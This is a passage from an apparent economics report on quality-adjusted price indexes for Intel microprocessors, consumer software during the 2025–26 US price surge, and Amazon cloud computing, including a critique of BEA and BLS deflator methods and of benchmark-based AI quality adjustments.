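They could not tell why the posted prices had stopped moving. Intel may have decided to earn more from its older chips, or it may have kept cutting prices through private discounts, so that list prices increasingly differed from what large customers paid. Intel does not release transaction prices for individual chips.

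### Measuring chips by their performance

Byrne and colleagues' preferred hedonic index comes from time-dummy regressions, each covering two adjacent years, with performance as the only characteristic. They measured performance with a score from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation that publishes computers' results on standard tasks. The sample has 177 chips, about half of the desktop models Intel introduced from 2000 to 2013. The prices are Intel's list prices for trays of 1,000.

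The regression uses only the first four quarterly prices of each chip. If Intel gave growing discounts on older chips, their later list prices overstate what buyers paid. If it gave no discounts, customers presumably bought fewer of the older chips as better ones appeared at the same price, and an unweighted regression would give these chips too much influence. Using early prices reduces the error in both cases, provided discounts at launch did not change systematically over time.

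| Average annual change | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI for microprocessors | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, early prices | **−42%** | **−46%** | **−42%** |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, specifications, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Hedonic, specifications, all prices | −41% | −25% | −12% |

The first period serves as a control because Intel was still repricing its old chips. All the methods showed steep price falls in that period, and the four hedonic indexes were within two percentage points of each other. The indexes diverged only after Intel stopped repricing. By 2013, prices were at 78% of their 2009 level according to the PPI but 11% according to the preferred index.

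The table also shows that a hedonic index can have much the same problem as a matched-model index. The last two rows use seven specifications, including clock speed and the number of cores (the separate processing units on a chip). After 2004, heat stopped Intel from raising clock speeds much further, so it added cores and improved their design. The quality implied by the specifications closely followed clock speed and did not rise from 2010 to 2013, while SPEC scores kept rising.

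### BLS repeats the test

In 2018, BLS economists rebuilt the data for 2009 to 2013 and ran the same regression. They found that prices fell 45% a year, close to the original estimate of 42%, but the result changed when they used a different measure of quality.

The preferred index uses SPEC's "speed" score, which measures how quickly a chip completes one task at a time. SPEC also publishes a "rate" score, for which the chip runs several copies of a task at once. BLS compared three chips with very different prices.

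| Chip | Cores | Price | Speed score | Rate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i3-6100 | 2 | $117 | 73 | 132 |
| i7-4790K | 4 | $339 | 71 | 183 |
| i7-5960X | 8 | $999 | 72 | 328 |

The speed score can't account for the third chip costing more than eight times as much as the first. Using the rate score reduced the estimated price decline to 30% a year and raised the share of price variation explained by the regression from 65% to 84%. Byrne and colleagues had reported that the two scores gave very similar results, and neither side has explained the discrepancy.

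Leaving out the number of cores probably accounts for part of the difference, if chips with more cores tend to have slightly higher speed scores. The coefficient on the speed score was about 2.9 in BLS's version, and the coefficient on the rate score was about 1.6. At 2.9, a chip with twice the speed score would cost more than seven times as much, so each gain in speed produces a very large quality adjustment.

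BLS then estimated models with all 512 combinations of the two scores and seven specifications. On average, the models showed prices falling 14% a year, and the original model, with the speed score alone, showed the steepest fall. The model with all nine variables showed a fall of 9% a year and explained 96% of the variation in prices.

The 42% estimate is therefore fragile, but this does not establish that 14% is correct. A quarter of the 512 combinations include neither performance score. A good fit is also weaker evidence than it seems. Intel's list prices follow specifications closely, so a model based on specifications can predict prices well and still miss a design improvement that all the new chips share. In the nine-variable model, the coefficient on the speed score was negative, so a chip that became faster on single tasks without any other change would count as worse.

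### The method BLS adopted

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) accepted that matched models no longer captured all quality change. The PPI has used a time-dummy regression for desktop chips since January 2018, and *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (BLS, 2018) sets out the model. Each regression covers two neighbouring quarters and, in the version BLS tested, only chips introduced in the previous 15 months. It always includes a performance score from PassMark, which collects test results from users of its software and covers many cheap chips that have no SPEC score.

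BLS chooses the other variables each quarter by cross-validation. The candidates are cores, threads (the streams of instructions a chip can handle at once), two clock speeds, memory on the chip, power and graphics. BLS splits the chips into ten groups, estimates each model on nine of them and predicts the prices in the tenth, until it has predicted the prices in every group. It repeats this 500 times with different random splits and selects the model with the smallest average squared error.

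In BLS's trial on past data, prices fell by 11% a year from early 2009 to late 2017. The quarterly results imply declines of about 15% a year through 2013 and 5% a year after that. BLS also recalculated the PPI for microprocessors with this method. From January 2009 to March 2015, when BLS stopped publishing the series, the official index fell by 31% and the recalculated one by 39%. BLS concluded that the official index had probably understated the fall, though not dramatically. But it had adjusted only the desktop chips, and expected that including notebook and server chips would have made the difference larger.

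BLS included PassMark in every model to capture improvements that the specifications miss. But in the trial, the coefficient on PassMark was negative in 18 of the 34 regressions. The signs of individual coefficients matter less than how well a model predicts prices, but in those quarters the model would have predicted a slightly lower price for a chip that performed better at the same specifications. The method may therefore still understate how much prices fell.

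Its quarterly results are also imprecise. The first official estimate was a rise of 0.71%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. According to Adams and Sawyer's data, Intel introduced no desktop chips that quarter, withdrew none and changed no prices. The rise probably came from chips passing the age limit and dropping out of the regression.

Adams and Sawyer tested the choice of a simple time-dummy model by simulating chip markets that resembled Intel's. In small samples, the simple model had smaller errors than more elaborate hedonic methods, even when they treated another method's result as the true value, because its estimates varied less from sample to sample. A version with separate indicators for entrants and exits did better than the simple model only with more than about 500 observations, and the real data for late 2017 had 183. For one pair of quarters in 2014, the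 matched-model index showed no change, which was usually closer to the true value than any hedonic estimate.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2018) extended the method to server chips in July 2018, and it later added notebook chips. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024) describes a correction for the error that comes from working in logs:

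price change = e^δ × (τ₂ ÷ τ₁) − 1,

where δ is the time-dummy coefficient and τ is the average of e^error across the chips in each quarter. Suppose δ is −0.05 and τ rises from 1.02 to 1.04 because prices have become more scattered. The measured fall is then 3.0% instead of 4.9%.

### Did progress itself slow down?

Some of the slowdown in the PPI may have been real. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a leading chip doubles about every two years. This growth had long lowered costs and raised performance at the same time. Using prices for memory chips, custom chips from contract manufacturers and Intel processors, the economist Kenneth Flamm concluded that this progress had slowed.

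The first two kinds of evidence are more useful here because a change in Intel's posted prices cannot explain them. Flamm's index for Intel chips gave broadly similar results to the specification indexes of Byrne and colleagues, but it also relies on detailed specifications, so it could miss the same improvements. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel also warn against using chip prices to infer how fast technology is advancing, even over moderately long periods.

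The decline in microprocessor prices could really have slowed even if the index was biased. For 2009 to 2013, an annual decline of 15% to 30% is easier to defend than either 6% or 42%. That range is bounded by the results of BLS's new method and its regression on the rate score.

### Checks for other indexes

The same evidence suggests several checks that anyone with item-level prices can run.

The simplest check is to count how many continuing items change price. In Adams and Sawyer's data, none of the 1,140 quarter-to-quarter comparisons of continuing chips from the second quarter of 2015 to the first quarter of 2018 shows a price change, so a matched-model index of those chips would have been flat. Another check, which requires performance data, is to add each item's age to a hedonic regression. Byrne and colleagues found that in the early years older chips were cheaper than new ones with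 the same performance, as expected if sellers reprice them, but in the later years they were more expensive. Similarly, Adams and Sawyer found that chips new in late 2017 cost 27% less than continuing chips with the same recorded characteristics.

One can then compare the index's movements in periods with and without new products. The largest quarterly fall in BLS's trial, 16% in early 2010, came when Intel introduced 13 chips and changed the prices of only 3 of the 32 continuing ones. AI services show the same pattern, with two months accounting for half of the fall in Zhu's index. A matched-model index is late but not biased if the prices of continuing items catch up a few months later, but it misses the improvement permanently if they never do.

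For items that leave the market, one can impute a final price relative and see how much the index changes. Erickson and Pakes developed a two-step hedonic method in 2011 that also allows for unrecorded quality, but it uses the price changes of continuing items to estimate how values change. Adams and Sawyer point out that it therefore fails when those prices never change. In their regression for late 2017, departing chips cost about 7% less than similar continuing ones, a gap well within the margin of error. The bias there came mainly from chips entering the market.

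Changing the performance measure is often the most revealing check on a hedonic index. The price fall for 2009 to 2013 was 45%, 30% or 9% a year depending on which variables BLS included. Tracking products in a fixed price range also helps. The average PassMark score of Intel chips costing $200 to $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, or 11.5% a year. If price rises in proportion to performance, the quality-adjusted price fell about 10% a year. If a 1% gain in performance raises the price by 2.6%, as in several of the regressions by Byrne and colleagues, it fell about 25% a year. Anyone reporting a hedonic index should therefore also report the coefficient on performance.

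The last check, comparing posted prices with what buyers pay, is usually the hardest to run. Flamm found no significant change after 2006 in the relationship between Intel's list prices and prices at an online retailer. But retail buyers account for only about a fifth of Intel's processor sales by volume, and large computer makers may get very different terms. Byrne and colleagues cite a report that Intel paid Dell $4.3 billion in rebates from 2003 to 2007. Without transaction prices, one can compare an index of early prices with an index of all prices. For 2009 to 2013, the early-price index fell by 42% a year and the all-price index by 27%, which suggests that later list prices are unreliable or apply to few sales.

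### Errors in the other direction

From 2000 to 2004 the PPI fell faster than any of the four hedonic indexes, possibly because new chips launched at a premium over older ones of the same quality. If so, a matched-model index would record each later markdown but not the high launch price, as with the seasonal shirts.

Launch premiums can also distort an index of early prices, but only if the premiums change. If the premium shrinks from 20% to 10% between two years, an index that uses only launch prices falls by 8% even if later prices stay the same. When Byrne and colleagues used only the first price of each chip, their estimate of the annual price decline from 2000 to 2004 rose from 42% to 54%.

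Changes in markups are harder to classify. If stronger competition forces Intel to accept lower margins, buyers pay less and a price index should fall, though it would be wrong to attribute the fall to better technology. But markups also affect hedonic coefficients, as Pakes argued. If Intel raises the prices of its fastest chips because no rival can match them, the same improvement in test scores is associated with a larger increase in price. In the regressions by Byrne and colleagues, the coefficient on performance was about 1 until 2003 and between 2 and 4 afterwards.

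Finally, users may not value everything a benchmark measures. The SPEC rate score measures how fast a chip runs several copies of a task at once, but extra cores do little for a program that can use only one. Byrne and colleagues cite research in which companies that could split their computing across several cores gained more from the new chips than companies that could not. Byrne and colleagues consider it implausible that the market placed little value on rising performance for so many years, and they are probably right about the market as a whole. But if only a minority of buyers benefit, an index that counts the full gain in the test score for every buyer will fall too fast.

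## Pricing software, and the United States price surge of 2025–26

A word processor has no real equivalent to a computer processor's clock speed, number of cores or test score. Its maker can list hundreds of functions, but most people use only a few, and the rest can make the program slower and harder to learn. File size and lines of code are easy to count, but buyers don't want more of either. Product descriptions rarely cover the things people do care about, such as whether the program crashes or opens a colleague's documents correctly. Compatibility also depends on which program the colleague uses, so its value can change while the software stays the same.

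A hedonic function for software therefore has to rely mostly on features that are either present or absent, such as whether an office suite includes a database. It will count an added program as an improvement but miss a large improvement to an existing one.

### Bundles, upgrades and subscriptions

Sellers also keep changing what a single price covers. Suppose a word processor and a spreadsheet cost $100 each, and the seller replaces them with a suite of both for $120. Someone who needs both programs now pays 40% less, while someone who needs only the word processor pays 20% more. A matched-model index shows neither change, because the separate programs are no longer sold and the suite has no earlier price.

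A seller might charge $200 for the full version of a program and $100 for an upgrade from the previous version, and an index has to follow the two prices separately. The upgrade price can also provide market evidence of the value of quality improvements. An owner who pays $100 to move from version 5 to version 6 must think the improvement is worth at least $100, while owners who keep version 5 presumably value it at less.

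Subscriptions remove this evidence, because customers never pay separately for a new version. The move from a licence to a subscription is also hard to price. Suppose a program that used to cost $240 outright is now sold only by subscription, at $7 a month. A customer who would have used the licence for four years effectively paid $5 a month, so the price has risen 40%. A customer who would have replaced it after two years effectively paid $10 a month, so the price has fallen 30%. If an analyst links the subscription into the index, the index shows neither change.

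### Studies of packaged software

The main academic studies cover packaged programs, which at least came in distinct versions. White, Abel, Berndt and Monroe (2004), in *Hedonic Price Indexes for Personal Computer Operating Systems and Productivity Suites*, regressed prices on product characteristics. Abel, Berndt and White (2007), in *Price Indexes for Microsoft*, tracked matched Microsoft products. Each method has the same weaknesses for software as for hardware.

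Prices and customers for prepackaged software both change with the season, a further difficulty that Copeland (2013) examined in *Seasonality, Consumer Heterogeneity and Price Indexes*. Tax software, for example, might cost $50 in winter and $20 after the filing deadline, until the next edition comes out at $50. A chained matched-model index would then fall too fast, as with the seasonal shirts.

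### What the official indexes use

The CPI category "computer software and accessories" covers ordinary software, mobile apps, video games, flash drives and blank discs, but not keyboards or webcams. BLS uses matched models for it, without explicit quality adjustment.

Until September 2026, BEA used this CPI series unchanged as its price index for consumer spending on software. BEA sometimes adjusts BLS price indexes for quality before using them, but Barbarino and colleagues point out that it did not adjust this one.

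Business software counts as investment in GDP, and BEA divides it into packaged software, custom software and software that firms write for their own use. BEA takes prices for packaged software from the PPI. The last kind has no selling price, so BEA relies on the cost of programmers' time and other inputs. An index of input costs misses gains in programmers' productivity. If AI tools let a team write the same program in half the time, the cost of an hour's programming would not reflect it. BEA has in the past lowered its deflator for packaged business software to allow for improvements that matched models were likely to miss, but it has made no such allowance for consumer software.

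### A rise of 20% in four months

Consumer software prices, as BEA measured them, fell by an average of 5.3% a year for about 25 years. The index fell from about 250 in 2000 to about 65 in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation, Accessible Data* (2026). The decline was so steady that a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the index up to the end of 2023 accounts for 99% of its variation. Cheaper digital distribution, outsourcing and competition from free web services are likely reasons for the decline. The index stopped falling in early 2024, then rose at an annualised rate of 73.1% between November 2025 and March 2026.

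The actual increase over the four months was the cube root of 1.731, minus 1, or about 20%. This undid roughly three and a half years of decline at the old pace. The annualised rate was nearly three times the previous record for a four-month period, set in April 2025.

Part of the increase was probably a rebound. The index had dropped at an annual rate of about 25% shortly before the surge, which began in November, a month of heavy discounts. O'Trakoun (2026), in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, reports that the index rose 14.5% in the twelve months to May 2026. This was the largest annual increase since the series began in 1977, but smaller than the rise from November to March alone. The index must therefore have fallen at least 4.6% between May and November 2025, unless prices dropped back in April and May 2026. Barbarino and colleagues report that the index was still climbing in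 April.

Seasonal patterns do not seem to explain the surge. BLS publishes no seasonally adjusted version of the series, but when Barbarino and colleagues applied a standard adjustment, it made little difference. However, they found that producer prices for software also tended to rise early in 2023 and 2024, so a rate annualised from these four months may exaggerate the trend.

### One price index with two weights

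The surge barely affected the CPI but had a large effect on the PCE price index. In March 2026, software and accessories made up 0.035% of the core CPI and 1.2% of the core PCE price index, both of which exclude food and energy. The same price series therefore had about 34 times as much weight in the core PCE price index as in the core CPI.

In a weighted index like the PCE, a category's contribution is about its average share of spending times the log change in its price. The log of 1.731 is 0.549, so software contributed 0.012 × 0.549, or 0.66 percentage points, to core PCE inflation at an annual rate. With the CPI weight, the same calculation gives about 0.02 points. Multiplying the weight by the percentage change, as people often do for small price changes, would overstate the PCE contribution by a third.

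Core PCE prices rose at an annual rate of 4.4% over the four months, and would have risen at about 3.7% without software. Software had a larger effect on core goods prices, which rose at an annual rate of 5.5%. It had a weight of 5.1% in core goods and accounted for 2.8 percentage points of that rate.

The weights differ because BLS asks households what they spent, while BEA starts from what businesses say they sold. In the 2024 Consumer Expenditure Survey, the average household spent $27.52 on software, $3.75 on portable memory and $3.48 on apps, games and ringtones for devices, or about $35 in total. BEA's figures build on the 2017 Economic Census, in which firms estimated the share of their sales that went to households. BEA puts 2017 consumer spending in the category at $94.7 billion, or about $730 for each of roughly 130 million households.

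Both figures are doubtful. The survey figure may be too low, because people may forget some of the small automatic charges they pay for software, and $35 would not buy a year of many common subscriptions. BEA's figure may be too high. Barbarino and colleagues cite the Goldman Sachs economist Manuel Abecasis, who suggested that it may include software that households buy for work. It may also include game subscriptions, which have a separate category in the CPI. If the true weight were halfway between the two, at about 0.6%, software would have added about 0.34 percentage points to core inflation instead of 0.66.

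### Flash drives in the software index

BEA deflated the category with a CPI series that includes flash drives, so a shortage of memory chips could raise the category's measured price even though it contains no flash drives. Software publishers account for 84% of the category, and hosting and data processing firms for the other 16%.

Demand from AI data centres was causing such a shortage. They need large amounts of storage, much of which uses the same flash memory as flash drives, and global prices for flash chips more than doubled in a year. Barbarino and colleagues checked the 20 best-selling flash drives on several shopping sites and found that their average price had risen 69% since November 2025, after hardly changing in the previous year. Blank DVDs fell 1%, CDs were unchanged and Blu-ray discs rose 10%. The equally weighted average increase for the four products was 19.5%, or 70.6%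 at an annual rate.

BLS does not publish the weight of flash drives and discs in the category. The spending survey suggests 11%. Barbarino and colleagues also estimated the weight by regressing four-month changes in the CPI series on changes in producer prices for software and for computer storage, with the weights constrained to sum to 1. Over the full period since the late 1990s, the estimated weight of storage was 13%, but the regression explained only 1% of the variation. From January 2024 to April 2026, the estimated weight was 30%, and the regression explained 35% of the variation.

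The 30% figure is weak evidence because the regression uses only seven non-overlapping four-month periods between January 2024 and April 2026. Higher flash prices cannot by themselves explain the increase in weight. If portable memory starts at 11% of spending and its price rises 70% while software prices rise 20%, portable memory's share reaches only about 15%. Portable memory could still have a larger weight than the survey implies, since BLS samples prices city by city and a few flash drives in a small local sample can have a large effect. Barbarino and colleagues do not take the model too literally, but they use the 30% figure in their main calculation.

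The equal weighting of flash drives and discs matters even more. Few people still buy blank CDs, so flash drives may account for nearly all of what households spend on portable memory. The table shows how much software and app prices must have risen over the four months for the whole category to rise by 20%, under different assumptions about accessories.

| Weight of accessories | Flash drives and discs weighted equally (up 19.5%) | Flash drives only (up 69%) |
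|---|---|---|
| 11%, from the spending survey | 20% | 14% |
| 30%, from the regression | 20% | −1% |

With equal weights, accessory prices rose about as fast as the category, so the accessories' share makes no difference. If the accessories are all flash drives, software prices rose by 14% in the survey case, or 48% at an annual rate. In the regression case, software prices hardly changed (−1%), and flash drives explain the entire surge. These figures use a simple weighted average. With a geometric average, which is closer to how BLS combines prices at this level, the −1% becomes a rise of about 4%.

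Producer prices provide a partial check, because the PPI for application software excludes flash drives. That index rose at an annual rate of about 30% over four months in early 2026, by far its fastest pace since at least 2015. By May it was 8.5% higher than a year earlier, the largest such increase since 1998, according to O'Trakoun. Software itself was therefore getting more expensive, at least before any allowance for quality. But 30% a year is only about 9% over four months, less than half the increase in the CPI series. If consumer software also rose by 9% and flash drives by 69%, flash drives would need a weight of about 18% to produce the 20% total, which is between the two estimates. The match is only suggestive, because the PPI also covers business software.

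### Removing the accessories

Barbarino and colleagues correct for the difference in coverage by subtracting the accessories' contribution. With a weight of 30% and a price increase of 70.6%, accessories contributed about 21.1 points of the 73.1% annualised rise. That leaves 52%, which they use as the rate for software without accessories. From this, they conclude that the mismatch explains about a quarter of the category's contribution to inflation.

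But 52 is only the number of points that software contributed to the original index, in which it had a weight of 70%. To get the rate of price change for software, one has to divide by that weight:

52% ÷ 0.70 = 74.3%.

For example, suppose apples make up 70% of the cost of a basket, pears make up 30%, and both prices rise by 10%. Apples contribute 7 percentage points to the basket's increase, but a basket of only apples would still cost 10% more.

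The same applies to BEA's category, where software and hosting make up the full 1.2% of core spending. Using a rate of 52% treats 30% of that spending as if its price had not changed. With the rescaled rate of 74.3%, software contributes 0.67 points to core PCE inflation, slightly more than the original 0.66. On the figures in the note, removing the accessories hardly changes the rate and explains none of the surge.

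Barbarino and colleagues calculate the 74.3% themselves and start their quality adjustment from it. They multiply the adjusted result by 0.7 again when they convert it into a contribution to inflation, so the same problem affects their later figures.

The mismatch was nonetheless a fault in the deflator, possibly a serious one. Across the possible weights in the table, it could account for anything from none of the surge to nearly all of it. Determining how much would require the actual weight and price change of the flash drives in the CPI sample, which BLS does not publish.

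### AI use inside a flat subscription

Many software companies have added AI features to flat-rate subscriptions. Each request uses computing power that the company pays for, so its costs rise as customers make more requests, and it may raise the subscription price to cover them. Barbarino and colleagues argue that a price index can then record greater use as a price increase.

Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month, of which $8 pays for the program and $2 covers 100 AI requests at 2 cents each. Customers start making 200 requests a month, and the company raises the price to $12. Neither the program nor a request has become more expensive. But a price collector sees the same subscription at a higher price, so a matched-model index rises 20%.

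Counting the whole $2 as extra quantity is probably too large an adjustment. Customers who pay nothing for an additional request will keep making requests until the next one is worth almost nothing to them, so the extra 100 requests may be worth less than the $2 they cost to provide. A subscriber who never uses the AI features gets nothing for the extra $2 and faces the full 20% increase. The right adjustment for a consumer index is between zero and $2, and estimating it would require data on how much subscribers use the features and what they would pay for them.

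Rising costs can also produce a genuine price increase. Barbarino and colleagues mention competition for data centre capacity, as demand for AI crowds out other computing. As evidence, they cite producer prices for data processing and hosting, which have risen 1.9% a year since the pandemic, about one percentage point faster than before. That is far too little to explain a 20% rise in software prices in four months.

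### Adjusting for better AI

Barbarino and colleagues estimated how much software had improved by comparing successive AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were current around the start and end of the surge. They collected 117 comparisons on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in fields such as coding, mathematics, law and medicine. Scores rose by an average of 39.4%. The gain was 56.5% from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, 38.3% from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and 25.3% from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

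They regard the 39.4% as an upper limit for consumer software, since few people use a spreadsheet for advanced mathematics. In their main scenario, only a quarter of it passes through to the quality of software. A quarter of 39.4% is 9.85% over four months, which compounds to 32.6% a year. Dividing the price change by the quality change gives

1.743 ÷ 1.326 = 1.3145,

so the annualised rise in software prices falls from 74.3% to 31.45%. The arithmetic is correct up to this point. When they put the result back into the PCE, however, they multiply it by 0.7, which reduces it to 22.0%. The next table compares their published rates with rates that give software its full weight.

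| Pass-through | Quality gain in four months | Published annual rate | Rescaled annual rate | Rescaled contribution to core PCE inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 52.0% | 74.3% | 0.67 points |
| 25% | 9.85% | 22.0% | 31.45% | 0.33 points |
| 50% | 19.7% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.02 points |

With 25% pass-through, the published contribution is 0.24 points, which would mean that measurement error accounted for nearly two-thirds of the original 0.66. With the rescaled contribution of 0.33, measurement error would account for half. Core PCE inflation over the four months would then have been about 4.05%, compared with 4.38% unadjusted and 3.96% in the note.

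The pass-through rate affects the result much more than the rescaling does. A rate of about 52% would remove the whole increase in software prices, and a higher one would turn it into a fall. Barbarino and colleagues present their figures as an illustration and give no evidence for choosing 25% over, say, 10% or 40%. A hedonic index would instead use a coefficient estimated from market prices, but nobody has estimated one for this case. The regressions for processors show that such a coefficient can vary a lot even for a product with good performance data.

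They also consider a case in which software prices should have kept falling by 5.3% a year, which would make the entire surge, and more, an error. Core PCE inflation would then have been 3.65%. This case is best read as an outer limit, because the index had already left that trend in early 2024, almost two years before the surge, and because it assumes that none of the surge came from companies charging more.

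### Is a gain in the score a gain in value?

Even with the right pass-through rate, a percentage increase in a benchmark score is a poor measure of improvement. Suppose one model goes from solving 10% of a set of tasks to solving 20%, and another goes from 90% to 95%. The first score rises by 100% and the second by 5.6%. But the first model's failures fall by only 11%, while the second's fall by half. Someone who has to check every answer for mistakes may well find the second improvement more valuable, though neither the rise in score nor the fall in failures measures what users would pay.

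Averaging the percentages makes this worse. A benchmark on which a model improves from 2% to 6% adds 200% to the total, as much as 20 benchmarks with gains of 10% each. The average therefore depends heavily on how many very hard tests it includes, and developers keep adding such tests as models start to score well on the older ones. Benchmark scales cause the same problem in price indexes for AI services, which use the scores directly.

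The improvement may also not reach the buyer. The benchmarks test the newest models, but a maker of consumer software may use a smaller and cheaper one, or may not have updated its AI features during those four months. Many products in the CPI category, such as games and simple apps, may have no AI features, so even 25% could be too high as an average for the whole category.

Timing is also a problem, because AI models were already getting better before November 2025. If software quality had been improving at 32.6% a year throughout 2024 and 2025, when the measured index was roughly flat, then quality-adjusted prices were falling by about 25% a year before they began to rise by 31%. The adjustment lowers both rates but leaves the sudden change between them just as large. Unmeasured quality improvements can make measured inflation too high for years, but they can explain a surge only if quality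 began to improve much faster at the same time, or if companies suddenly began to charge for improvements they had previously given away. The second explanation is plausible, since adding AI to a subscription gives a company a reason to raise its price, but Barbarino and colleagues do not test it.

### BEA's new software deflator

BEA stopped relying on the CPI series alone in its annual update of 30 September 2026. According to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the new deflator for consumer software is a composite of three indexes:

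- the CPI for computer software and accessories
- the PPI for game software publishing
- the PPI for hosting and related IT infrastructure services.

BEA (2026) said it chose the new deflator because of the composition of the category. The new deflator covers hosting, which made up 16% of the category in 2017 but was not in the CPI series, and it includes a separate index for games. Flash drives still affect the deflator, but less than before, because the CPI series is now one of three components. If the CPI series had half the weight and the other two indexes did not change, a 20% rise in it, like the one in early 2026, would raise the composite by 10%.

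The composite adds no explicit quality adjustment, so any improvement that BLS misses in one of the three indexes is also missing from BEA's combined index. The hosting PPI has quality problems similar to those of other cloud computing prices. The new deflator addresses the mismatch, which Barbarino and colleagues could at least partly measure, but does not change how AI features are treated.

BEA (2026) has published revised figures for the first quarter of 2021 through the first quarter of 2026. It did not revise earlier years, so comparing software prices from before 2021 with later ones presumably now mixes two deflators.

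The update also changed the treatment of legal services and portfolio management. Before the release, analysts expected the three changes together to lower core PCE inflation by about 0.2 points, according to Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026). TD Securities, quoted in FXStreet's *United States* (2026), expected about 0.15 points for the year to May and almost no effect on Federal Reserve policy. Advisor Perspectives' *PCE Makeover* (2026) put the effect of the software change alone at roughly 0.1 points. Because software has a weight of about 1.2%, measured software inflation in the year to May would have to be about 8 points lower to produce that effect, or around 6% rather than 14.5%. The 6% is very approximate because the 0.1 is rounded.

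The timing drew suspicion because inflation had been above the Federal Reserve's 2% target for about five years and the independence of the statistical agencies was in dispute. In an August 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, the writers insisted that BEA and its parent department had an obligation to explain the decisions publicly. For software, the case for a change was strong whatever its effect on inflation, because a price index for flash drives and blank discs does not belong in a deflator for web hosting. A fuller account of the composite's weights would help outsiders judge how well it fits.

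### The latest readings

The CPI for software and accessories has since fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported a fall of 2.2% in August 2026, a rise of 0.4% in September and a fall of 1.5% in October, for a total fall of 3.3% over the three months. BLS gives a standard error of 1.27 percentage points for the October change, so that fall could easily be noise. Noise is not a plausible explanation for the earlier 20% rise over four months, even allowing for larger errors at the time.

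The category's weight in the whole CPI was 0.030% in September, and its effect on the October total rounded to zero. BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026) shows the PCE price index up 3.8% over the year and the core index up 3.3%, both with the new deflators. Under the old deflator, the recent fall in the CPI series would have passed directly into the PCE index and lowered core inflation by about 0.16 percentage points at an annual rate between July and October. The composite will dampen both falls and rises in that series, so it will not always lower measured inflation.

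## Pricing cloud computing

A cloud customer rents computing from a provider's data centre instead of buying machines. The basic product is an hour of a virtual machine, a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. Providers list each virtual machine with its number of virtual processors, memory and usually disk space, and the customer chooses an operating system and a region. Providers also sell storage, priced per terabyte per month, and databases, which combine a virtual machine with database software. Online software subscriptions are sometimes called cloud services too, but BLS classifies them as software.

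Because customers use cloud servers remotely, a provider can change the hardware without changing the listing. In the second quarter of 2019, Google changed the clock speed of its processors in one region but kept its listings and prices the same. More often, a provider launches new hardware under a new name. In November 2017, Amazon introduced its M5 machines at the same price as the M4 and claimed that they performed 14% better. A matched-model index treats Google's upgraded machines as unchanged and Amazon's as new products, so it records neither improvement unless the provider also cuts the price of something already on sale.

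### Amazon's prices from 2009 to 2016

In *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021) collected past prices from archived copies of the website of Amazon Web Services, the largest provider. The prices are quarterly, cover three American regions and include those of 55 virtual machine configurations. For virtual machines and databases, they ran a time-dummy regression on each pair of adjacent quarters. The characteristics in the virtual machine regressions included memory, disk space, operating system and Amazon's own rating of processing power, the EC2 Compute Unit (ECU). For storage they used matched models, because a terabyte stays much the same from year to year.

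| Amazon product | Method | Period | Annual rate reported | Compound rate from the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | Hedonic | 2009–16 | −6.9% | −8.9% |
| Databases | Hedonic | 2010–16 | −11.6% | −13.8% |
| Storage, first terabyte | Matched-model | 2009–16 | −18.1% | −21.5% |

The last column is better for comparisons with other indexes because the virtual machine index falls from 100 to 48.7 in seven and three-quarter years, whereas a fall of 6.9% a year would have left it at about 57. Byrne and colleagues report that storage prices fell by an average of 17.3% a year across all price tiers.

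Prices did not change in most quarters. The index for virtual machines fell 28% in the first quarter of 2014, and the database index fell 41% in the next quarter. Measured in logs, the 28% drop was nearly half of the virtual machine index's total fall. Around that time, Amazon dropped most of its existing machines and introduced much better ones at similar prices. Microsoft had just begun to post its own cloud prices, and Byrne and colleagues suspect that Amazon was responding to the competition.

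The index uses prices for customers who rent by the hour with no commitment. Amazon charges less to those who pay in advance, bid for spare capacity or buy in bulk, so a customer who gradually moves to these cheaper terms sees their average price fall faster than the index until the move is complete. Amazon doesn't publish sales by product, so every listing has the same weight in the index. This could matter for storage, where the reported fall was 18.1% a year for the first terabyte but only 11.6% for the largest customers' tier. If most of the revenue comes from very large customers, the simple average overstates the fall in storage prices.

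### Price per unit of performance

Coyle and Nguyen (2018), in *Cloud Computing and National Accounting*, used a simpler method for the United Kingdom. They divided the price of each Amazon M-line machine by its ECU rating, from early 2010 to the third quarter of 2018. They found significant price declines with and without this adjustment. In *Cloud Computing, Cross-Border Data Flows and New Challenges for Measurement in Economics* (2020), they added that official deflators did not capture the rapid fall in quality-adjusted prices.

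Dividing price by performance needs no regression and works with a handful of products. But it is equivalent to a double-log hedonic function with a coefficient of exactly 1 on processing power and 0 on everything else. Byrne and colleagues' regressions on Amazon's prices gave quite different median coefficients, 0.21 on processing power and 0.63 on memory, so doubling the processing power raised the price by about 16% and doubling the memory raised it by about 55%.

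If the M5's ECU rating had risen by the 14% that Amazon claimed and nothing else had changed, its price per unit of performance would have fallen by 12.3%. With a coefficient of 0.21, its quality-adjusted price would have fallen by only 2.7%. The larger figure suits a customer whose programs are limited by processor speed. Even 2.7% may overstate the fall for a customer who mainly needs memory for a large database.

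### The BLS models

In *Exploring Quality Adjustment in PPI Cloud Computing* (2023), Steven Sawyer and Claire O'Bryan of the Bureau of Labor Statistics adapted the method of Byrne and colleagues. They ran time-dummy regressions on each pair of neighbouring quarters from the second quarter of 2017 to the second quarter of 2019, separately for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The three companies had about two-thirds of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in 2018.

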